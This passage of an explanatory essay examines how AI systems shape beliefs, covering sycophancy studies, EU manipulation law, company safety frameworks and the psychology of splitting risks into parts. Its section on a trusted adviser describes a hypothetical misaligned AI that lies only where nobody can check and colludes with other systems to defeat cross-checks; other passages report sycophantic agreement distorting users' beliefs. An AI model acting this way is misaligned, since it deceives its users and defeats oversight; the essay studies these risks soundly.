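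Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of harm was rarer. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. When the AI distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and rarely by inventing facts. Most of these conversations escalated as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it.

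Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. The more severe these factors were, the more often the researchers found both potential and actual harm.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs did too, probably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice in ways they regretted. A company that trained its models on raw ratings would risk rewarding the errors that users don't notice. Anthropic's own preference model scores answers during training. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, choosing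 the answers it scored highest barely changed how many were disempowering.

These rates are rough estimates. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Small errors also matter when cases are this rare. If the model wrongly gave the top rating to one conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. The researchers probably also missed some cases, because they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. A person who slowly stops checking what an AI says might never have a conversation that looks alarming on its own.

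Among the conversations that users rated, the share with harmful potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began leaving ratings.

### Product settings

Morrin and colleagues suggest that companies influence beliefs through ordinary design choices, or "dials". They describe a chatbot's statements as testimony and say the dials affect how much weight people give it. Much of this is hypothesis. The table separates their hypotheses from the evidence, most of which comes from other researchers. The evidence on warmth comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

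| Setting | What Morrin and colleagues suspect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Themes return and develop, so a private theory seems more plausible | Longer histories make models mirror their users more |
| Warmth | Users become attached and accept more of what the AI says | Training for warmth can make models less accurate and more sycophantic |
| Agreement | Users become convinced faster | The experiment by Rathje and colleagues |
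| Personalisation | Users feel understood and see fewer opposing views | Mixed: GPT-4 with basic facts about its opponents usually beat human debaters, but tailoring added only 0.4 points in the large British experiments |
| Length of answers | Longer answers seem more reliable | Longer answers made users more confident even when they were no more accurate |
| Speed of replies | Fast replies prolong sessions and leave less time to check elsewhere | A prediction so far |

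The evidence on memory and warmth is about how models behave. Nobody has shown that switching on a chatbot's memory makes its users' beliefs more extreme over several months, though a company could test this by giving the feature to a random half of its users. Companies can also change a model's behavior by accident. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a routine update had made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. As far as Morrin and colleagues know, the company has not published data on how this affected users.

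In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how the tone and detail of a single AI answer affected the beliefs of 304 Americans. Participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's answer and rated them again. Answers that were neutral in tone moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position, very confident answers 13.2 and hesitant ones 10.6. Including more facts, statistics and citations added roughly 4 points. Only neutral answers made people significantly more likely to switch sides than hesitant answers did.

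On the factual claims, the share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80%, since the AI was always right. The experiment therefore can't show how far people would have followed it if it had been wrong. In 19% of cases people moved away from the AI's position, though often because they had misread what that position was.

### An adviser worth trusting

An AI that is usually right could be more dangerous than one that flatters, if it ever had aims of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. Customers resist a salesman because they know he wants something from them. But a politician with an excellent AI adviser has good reason to believe it, because its advice keeps working.

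Most of what makes people believe a claim would favour the AI. It has a good record, the politician's colleagues rely on it too, and it can repeat a point in many settings and present it as good for her career. Careful checking is the main obstacle, but it takes time, and a politician who checks everything may lose to rivals who don't. She would also have to stay alert all the time, because the AI would need to succeed only occasionally, on the decisions that mattered. It would only have to make her believe something mildly surprising, such as that a longtime adviser was working against her.

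An AI's good record on checked statements offers less protection than it seems to. An AI that lies at random in one statement out of every thousand has about a 61% chance of telling no lies in 500 checked statements. If it lies only about things that nobody can check, its record will never reveal the lies.

The critic who compared AI to biased human experts said that technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that many have political leanings. These advisers have influence without being extremely persuasive. The critic expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless events became so hard to follow that leaders couldn't understand them even with help from rival advisers. The critic also doubted that developers would leave their models free to give any answer on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned.

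The post's author answered that a biased human expert has rarely been able to influence many decision-makers at once, and that leaders have mostly judged the expert's claims themselves. The first point seems stronger. Human advisers usually have different biases, which a leader can weigh against one another, but officials who consult the same model may all hear the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. That is a good reason to avoid large shared memories across a government's AI systems and to have competing systems check each other's claims, as the post proposes. It isn't clear that these checks would work, because the systems might collude, or the politician might dismiss their disagreement as a glitch.

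For now the critic's comparison seems about right, because current systems make mistakes that officials can catch and politicians still have other people to ask. The comparison will become less reassuring if politicians start using the adviser to check its own advice.

### A fourth mechanism, or a multiplier?

Google DeepMind's map lists trust and rapport in a separate row, while Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and deference as factors that amplify other harms. Based on the odds form, both approaches seem partly right.

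Suppose an assistant tells the bridge voter that the bridge is unsafe, without giving an argument, showing her any reports or forging anything. How much her belief should change depends on how much she trusts the assistant. If she thinks it would say this nine times as often about an unsafe bridge as about a safe one, her confidence that the bridge is unsafe should rise from 20% to 69%. If she thinks it would say so only one and a half times as often, her confidence should rise to only 27%.

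So there is a fourth mechanism, better called testimony than trust. Testimony changes a belief when someone accepts a claim because of its source. Trust determines how large the change is, and it also strengthens the other three mechanisms. A trusting voter checks an argument less carefully, doesn't wonder which reports are missing and accepts a photograph as genuine. People had no trusting relationship with the AI in the eight-week field experiment, where covert arguments barely changed attitudes.

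The evidence for the multiplier is suggestive. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the same chatbot causes far fewer spirals when the user stops assuming it is impartial. Sharma and colleagues found more harm where users were attached or deferential, but the same AI model rated both harm and attachment from the same transcripts. The link could also arise because people who already hold strange beliefs become attached more easily.

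A better test would give identical one-line verdicts to new users and to people who have relied on an assistant for months. If the long-term users changed their beliefs more, trust alone would be strengthening the effect of the assistant's testimony, since the verdicts would contain no arguments or evidence. The test would also need to vary how people came to trust the assistant. Months of accurate answers, unlike months of friendly conversation, are a reason to believe the next answer, so an experiment that didn't separate the two couldn't show whether people were relying on the assistant too much.

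## How laws and company safety frameworks divide up influence

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to classify AI influence without waiting for experiments like these. Researchers can leave borderline cases unresolved, but once a law or company framework uses a category, someone has to decide whether a particular product belongs in it. That decision can lead to a large fine or a delayed release.

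### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate people. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system violates the ban only if it meets all four of the ban's conditions.

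- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that people would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

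A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because no other breach of the Act carries a higher fine, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

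The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, so the Commission had to.

| Technique | How the Commission understands it | Some of its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | People remain unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to them | Images that flash by too quickly to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, misdirection |
| Purposefully manipulative | The design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically through biases or vulnerabilities | Background audio that makes users anxious, messages tailored to personal weaknesses |
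| Deceptive | False or misleading information deceives people, or aims to, and so influences what they do | A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice, a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and that the European Parliament's amendments added the other two. Without them the ban might have had little effect, since the evidence that imperceptible signals can change beliefs is weak. Misdirection means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. It is an odd entry in the first row because it is a form of selective presentation, and people can see what the system is showing them.

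The Commission's account of manipulation includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so it covers some of the pressure that a definition based on hidden influence leaves out. A technique can also be "purposefully" manipulative without any human intending it to be. The ban can still apply if a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them won approval from the people who rated its answers.

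But the origin of a false statement can matter. Suppose again that a chatbot falsely tells the bridge voter that engineers condemned the bridge last spring. If a campaign told it to say this, or if it learned in training that such claims work, it is using a deceptive technique. If it made the claim up, as language models sometimes do, the Commission may excuse it, provided that the company warned users about such errors, built in safeguards, and did not intend or deploy the system for a sensitive area such as health or elections.

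The harm condition narrows the ban much further. El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated harm to a person's decision-making as worth preventing even if the person ended up better off. Under Article 5, harm to decision-making alone isn't enough. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and concludes that the ban doesn't cover it because it isn't likely to do significant harm. Authorities weighing the harm should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

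The ban also doesn't cover changing someone's opinion if that never leads to a decision. In 2023 *Strengthening the EU AI Act* urged lawmakers to cover manipulated preferences as well as behaviour, but the ban's wording still refers to behaviour. Most of the chatbot experiments measured opinions, so a regulator couldn't rely on them alone to show a breach. The regulator wouldn't have to wait for harm to happen, though, because likely effects are enough.

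### Sound arguments, a feed that omits and a fabricated video

The table applies these conditions to systems that might influence people in the town with the old bridge. The results are interpretations of the guidelines, not rulings.

| System | Banned technique? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains correctly what rust stains mean | No | Makes no difference | Lawful persuasion |
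| A feed hides the two clean inspection reports from voters | Probably | Probably not | Outside the ban |
| A feed hides the two reports of cracks from drivers | Probably | Yes, if the bridge is likely to fail | Banned |
| A fabricated video shows voters a crack that doesn't exist | Yes | Probably not | Outside the ban, though it needs a label |
| A fabricated video of a relative asks the voter for money | Yes | Yes, if she loses a large sum | Banned |

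The chatbot uses none of the three techniques, so it is lawful whatever happens afterwards. It would be lawful even if its sound advice about food led someone to develop an eating disorder, which El-Sayed and colleagues would count as outcome harm.

The Commission expects a system that persuades lawfully to explain its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to judge that information for themselves. A campaign chatbot told to hide its purpose doesn't meet that standard, even if every argument it makes is sound. It might still fall outside the ban if nobody suffers significant harm. The Commission also gives weight to consent, so an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a language if users know about them and freely agree.

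The feed is harder to classify because everything in it is true. Besides misdirection, the Commission points to consumer law, where the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Seeing only the reports of cracks is enough to change the voter's vote, so the feed probably meets the third condition. However, a slightly higher tax bill is unlikely to count as significant harm.

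If the feed hid the reports of cracks instead, her confidence would fall to about 6%, and she might keep driving over a bridge she would otherwise avoid. The law can therefore prohibit one feed and allow another that omits information in the same way, depending on which reports are missing. That is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent injuries, but it gives much less protection to someone who just wants to know what she isn't being shown.

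Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with feeds more directly. It requires online platforms to be transparent about their recommendation systems, and the largest platforms and search engines must also assess the risks those systems create. Both duties apply without proof that a particular selection of content changed a particular decision.

The fabricated video clearly uses deception, but it may also fail to meet the harm condition if it only changes votes. The Commission's main list covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Damage to society can make these harms worse, but it isn't clear that distorting a local vote would be enough by itself to meet the condition. A separate part of the AI Act requires people who make deepfakes with AI to label them. The Commission thinks visible labels reduce the risk of deception, though it accepts that some labelled fakes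 may still fall under the ban.

The ban also poorly fits influence that works through trust. An honest, accurate assistant that people stop checking uses none of the three techniques. The Commission does discuss a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could fall under the ban if it led to self-harm. A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not a qualifying vulnerability under this second ban, but the Commission says exploiting it could breach the first.

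The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since expanded Article 5 to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The recitals explaining the change concern only such material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They prohibit a type of content rather than a way of influencing people. A company breaks them if it offers a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. These bans should be easier to enforce than the one on manipulation because nobody has to prove that an image distorted anyone's decision.

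### Assessing a model before anyone misuses it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses risks from the model itself, before any product has harmed someone. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep adding safeguards until it is.

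*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Distorted beliefs count even if no decision follows. A fabricated video aimed at a whole electorate would be an obvious concern. A company would also have reason to examine how well its model argues, even though arguing well is legal under Article 5.

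A European regulator can ask whether a particular use of a model has met the four conditions of the ban, and whether the company took the possibility of large-scale manipulation seriously before releasing the model. The second question doesn't require a victim, but its answer depends much more on how the company chooses to test the model.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company graded each risk on a scale from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical". Its recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion by April 2025, Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

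That month OpenAI replaced the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion out of both its three tracked categories and its "research categories". The research categories cover risks that might become severe but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, such as sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

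There is a fair case for this. Persuasion is clearly measurable, but it fits the last criterion poorly. The effect of a conversation with a chatbot mostly fades within months, and covert arguments barely moved attitudes in the eight-week field experiment. A framework for sudden catastrophes may be the wrong place to address harm that builds up slowly. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

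Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who wrote about superpersuasion, objected strongly in his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also thought it was generally a mistake to defend only against dangers that people can describe in detail beforehand.

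One replacement measure, the rule against political campaigning, restricts what customers may do, and OpenAI can enforce it only when it notices violations. The rule doesn't address a model that persuades people without a customer asking it to, or a stolen model run elsewhere. The Model Spec covers how the model should behave, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the model would be if it behaved differently. A company that no longer measures a capability regularly may also be late to discover that the capability has become dangerous.

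Regulation has since led OpenAI to address the subject again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers harmful manipulation as one of the main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI also said that its 2025 Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that framework does not track persuasion as a frontier capability.

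### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that could trigger extra safeguards. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

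Once a model reaches the threshold, Google has to make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it to the public. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, reasoning that manipulation does damage more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself. It also says the threshold is exploratory and may change substantially.

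The threshold depends more on results than on technique. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "manipulative capabilities" but, unlike the map by the company's researchers, does not list tactics. That is probably sensible, because the number of tactics predicted little in the researchers' study of 10,101 people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

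Some kinds of influence fit the definition badly. For example, a voter who sees a fabricated video on social media has never interacted with the model that made it. The framework also lists the threshold under misuse, which means someone exploiting the model to cause harm, so it doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion without anyone intending it. Google says it has other safety practices for risks outside the framework.

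Version 3.1 introduced earlier warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post in the frontierrisk newsletter, welcomes the idea but points out that the company still relies mainly on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The new levels cover weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to evade oversight, but not manipulation, even though it seems the risk most likely to build up gradually.

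The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also sorts risks mainly by where they come from. "Influence and manipulation" is in its chapter on malicious use, next to a section on AI-generated content and crime, which covers scams and deepfakes. People's growing reliance on AI comes much later, among systemic risks, under the heading of human autonomy. This arrangement helps a government decide who should act, since police can pursue fraud but can't police people's reliance on AI. However, it spreads the ways AI can change beliefs across the report, so a reader who wants to know their total effect has to combine several sections.

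### When the score leaves out the definition

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion and manipulation as significant shifts of opinion through dialogue, especially by "non-transparent or unfair cognitive influence" and often against the target's interests. It reports that in tests of ten recent models, between 82.2% and 98.8% of attempts to change an opinion succeeded. These success rates count changes of opinion whether or not the influence was non-transparent, unfair or against the target's interests.

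The high percentages come from tests in which each model argued with another AI model playing a voter, not with a person. An attempt counted as a success if the voter's stated opinion moved at all in the intended direction, and the average shift ranged from 2.69 to 5.21 points on the researchers' scale. An earlier edition of the report included an experiment with human participants on nine controversial topics, which found that more capable models were generally more persuasive.

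These results are also a poor guide to how people would respond. Liu and colleagues say that language models have a bias towards compliance, because their training rewards them for pleasing users. The results also differ between two tests with AI targets. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate at changing opinions, 82.2%, but the highest at changing votes, 94.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 98.8% for opinions and 77.4% for votes.

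A bigger problem is that the score ignores unfairness, which is part of the definition. If one model explains to a simulated voter what rust stains mean, another invents an inspection report, and both raise the voter's estimate that the bridge is unsafe by the same amount, they get the same score. A company could lower its model's score by making the model worse at explaining things, but the score wouldn't change if the model switched from lies to equally effective sound arguments.

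The same gap affects the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose. They trained two small models to resist persuasion, first on 9,566 records of human behaviour and then with a reward that depended largely on keeping their original opinion when that opinion was strong. The average shift in opinion fell from 3.56 to 1.34 points for one model and from 3.29 to 1.68 for the other. Tests of programming and scientific knowledge showed no loss of general ability.

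Those tests can't show whether the models got better at rejecting bad arguments or just became more stubborn. A voter who never changed her mind would score very well on them, but she would also ignore an engineer's accurate warning about a crack. Liu and colleagues could check this by giving the trained models both sound and false arguments and reporting the results separately. A useful defence would reduce the effect of the false arguments much more than that of the sound ones.

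## What dividing a risk into mechanisms does to the estimate

The Shanghai laboratory's score can't distinguish lies from sound explanations, which is a good reason to measure kinds of influence separately. But an analyst who does so still has to estimate the total risk, and splitting a risk can distort that estimate. Psychologists have studied this distortion since the 1970s, though in judgments about car trouble, illness and travel rather than AI.

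### What separate estimates make easier

Evidence about one mechanism often has little bearing on another. The field experiment in which covert arguments barely moved attitudes is a reason to lower the estimate for hidden campaigns, but not the estimate for an engineer whose only display is under an AI system's control. An analyst with a single overall estimate would have to decide how far the experiment should lower it, and readers couldn't check that decision. With separate estimates, she can change only the one for hidden campaigns. Separate estimates also help when a new defence or a changed forecast affects only one mechanism.

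Dividing the risk into mechanisms also keeps a disagreement about mind control from determining the estimates for every other mechanism. People disagreed over the word "superpersuasion" partly because they pictured different things, such as hypnosis, bribery or ordinary talk. Someone who thinks hypnotic text is impossible can assign it a probability of zero, but still has to estimate what a trusted assistant could do.

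### Adding the parts back together

Suppose an analyst estimating the chance of a disaster sees three ways it could happen. She gives 5% to forged evidence, 8% to dependence on a trusted assistant and 1% to hypnotic messages. The total probability depends on how the three are related.

| Relationship between the routes | Calculation | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive (no two can happen together) | 5% + 8% + 1% | 14% |
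| Independent | 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.99) | 13.5% |
| Fully overlapping (the less likely routes happen only when the likeliest does) | The largest of the three | 8% |

Removing the hypnotic route would lower the independent figure only from 13.5% to 12.6%. The least plausible route hardly affects the total, even if people spend most of a debate on it.

The relationship between the mechanisms matters more when their probabilities are larger. Beth Barnes estimated the chances of AI passing her three tests of persuasion at 15%, 30% and 30%. The chance of it passing at least one could then be anywhere from 30% to 75%, depending on how the outcomes are related, and would be 58% if they were independent. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because better language models would help with all three tests.

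Mechanisms overlap in this way when they share a cause. Trust strengthens every other mechanism, so a future in which people have stopped checking what their assistants tell them might also account for much of the risk from forgeries. If 4 of the 5 percentage points for forged evidence describe disasters that the analyst has already counted under dependence, the sum of 14% includes them twice, and the total should be 10%.

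With safeguards, a shared cause has the opposite effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. If five systems each had a 1% chance of failing and were independent, all five would fail together once in 10 billion cases. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables all of them would make that outcome about ten million times as likely. A politician who checks her AI adviser against four other assistants may have the same problem if all five use the same model. So an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will tend to overestimate the chance that at least one route succeeds, but underestimate the chance that every safeguard fails.

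Experts are also often too sure of the individual numbers. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors were unrelated, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time.

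### Influences that work only in combination

The sums above assume that each route could cause the disaster by itself, but sometimes no single influence is enough. Suppose an official will close the old bridge once she is 30% confident that it is unsafe. She starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An AI system then gives her an argument about rust that doubles her odds, a selection of reports that triples them, and a forged photograph that doubles them again.

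| What reaches the official | Odds multiplied by | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% |
| The argument alone, or the photograph alone | 2 | 9.5% |
| The reports alone | 3 | 13.6% |
| The argument and the photograph | 4 | 17.4% |
| The reports and either of the others | 6 | 24% |
| All three, treated as independent evidence | 12 | 38.7% |

Three research teams that each tested one influence would all report that the official stays far below her threshold. Adding their results together wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the separate gains of 4.5, 8.6 and 4.5 percentage points would take her only to about 23%. This sum is too low because the influences multiply her odds. The photograph adds 4.5 points by itself but almost 15 if it arrives after the other two.

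The 38.7% depends on her treating the three pieces of evidence as independent. If the photograph shows the same rust stains that the argument describes, the two may amount to one piece of evidence. A careful official would then stop at 24% and leave the bridge open. But she may not notice the connection, and a system that produced all three could hide it, as it could with a crowd of fake neighbours. Her decision depends on whether she believes the evidence is independent, even if it isn't.

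Testing every combination of mechanisms doubles the number of participant groups with each mechanism added. Three influences that may each be present or absent require eight groups, and the six mechanisms on Google DeepMind's map would require 64, or 32,000 people at 500 per group. A smaller design would test the whole system as users encounter it, then remove one mechanism at a time, which takes seven groups. The results would need careful interpretation, because in the official's case removing any one of the three influences would keep the bridge open, so each would look decisive.

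### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown.

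People who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing branches' share to "other". The table compares the share they gave to "other" with the combined share that people who saw the full tree gave to "other" and the missing branches.

| Who judged | Missing branches | Share that belonged in "other" | Share they put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
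| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still shown. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among students whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief. In a second study, people with shortened trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. An incomplete list can therefore distort the shares and lower the estimate of the whole risk.

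The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully.

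The "correct" shares in the table come from other people's estimates, not breakdown records, so the figures can show that estimates are inconsistent but not that they are wrong. Still, the problem is probably worse with AI, because mechanics have seen cars fail for reasons that aren't on the diagram, whereas nobody has much experience of AI changing beliefs on a large scale. Kokotajlo's 2020 list of six persuasion tools has no entry for a writing assistant that finishes people's sentences or for a forged photograph, so the Lancaster rail delays would have fallen under "other".

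### Why naming causes can make a risk seem larger

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People usually judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident". Listing specific causes, which the paper calls "unpacking", can remind people of those causes or draw more attention to them.

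Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half also estimated the chances of three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a 50% chance, but doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The estimated chance of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

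Those doctors had to make their answers add up to 100%. In another test, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
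| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these had to happen, so the total should have been 100%. Every average was also higher than the frequency in published research, so asking about each one separately had done more than correct for forgetfulness. When the researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

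Asking a different specialist about each AI mechanism and adding up the answers uses the same design that produced the 164% total. Naming more possibilities can also affect decisions. Among students given a case of headache and fever, 32% recommended a brain scan when the description named five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes random error as a rival explanation. In a simple version, someone estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads one case in ten. An outcome with a true probability of *p* then gets an average estimate of 0.8*p* + 0.1. If two outcomes cover every possibility, their average estimates still add up to 100%, but with four outcomes the total is 120%, and the excess grows as the list gets longer.

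Random error fits the pattern well, but it probably can't explain all of the 164%. If misreading were equally common for every outcome, no average estimate could be lower than the rate of misreading. The lowest average was 14%, so the rate could be at most 14%, which would produce a total of only 128%. Whatever the cause, an analyst who splits a risk more finely should expect a higher total even if she has learned nothing new about the risk.

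Koehler, Brenner and Tversky note in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that spelling out the alternatives to an event generally makes the event seem less likely. A sceptic could therefore lower people's estimates of the risk from persuasive AI by listing ways society might resist it, while a worried writer could raise them by listing ways society might fail to.

### Why naming causes can also make a risk seem smaller

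Later experiments found limits to the unpacking effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples had no effect on estimates, while naming unusual ones lowered them. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease". The proposed explanation is that people think about the named examples instead of the more common ones they would otherwise have thought of. A description of AI influence that begins with hypnosis might lower estimates in the same way, by turning attention away from chatbots and search results.

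*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) also found, in four experiments with 1,115 people, that varied examples led to higher estimates overall than similar ones. A trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" seems more likely than one to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Detail can also lower an estimate by making an event harder to think about. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that people often took this difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely, especially when the details already came easily to mind.

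*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) provides the closest evidence on whether one implausible route weakens the case for the others. In the study, 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They then marked how likely infection was on an unnumbered scale, later scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 when one kind of flea carried the infection. It rose to 61 when the text named seven kinds, as support theory predicts. But when the text also gave each kind its own probability, such as 8%, the average fell to 48, although the seven figures added up to 58%.

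Adding a single tiny risk had a similar effect. Some people read that a medicine gives 70% of users a headache by acting on a protein. Others read that it gives 70.001% of users a headache, 70% through one protein and 0.001% through another. The second group read about a slightly higher risk but rated a headache as less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5. Both groups found the information about equally credible, so mentioning the second protein didn't make people distrust the rest. The second group seems to have come closer to averaging the two probabilities than to adding them.

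If people react to AI risks as participants did in the headache study, adding hypnosis at 1% to a list of mechanisms would make the whole risk seem smaller to readers, even if they believed every number. No experiment here tested that, and the difference in the headache study was modest. Printing the total beside the parts might not help much, because the study's participants had also seen the total.

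These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. The doctors had to estimate the probabilities of possibilities that someone had named, and their estimates were too high. The people who read about fleas and headaches already had the probabilities and only had to form an impression of the total, and that impression was too low. An analyst could therefore overestimate a risk by judging its parts separately, and her readers could then underestimate it when they saw her table.

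### Errors that cancel, and what "other" can repair

Overlooking causes of a risk lowers the estimate, and considering each named cause separately usually raises it. An analyst who lists only some of the mechanisms can make both errors at once.

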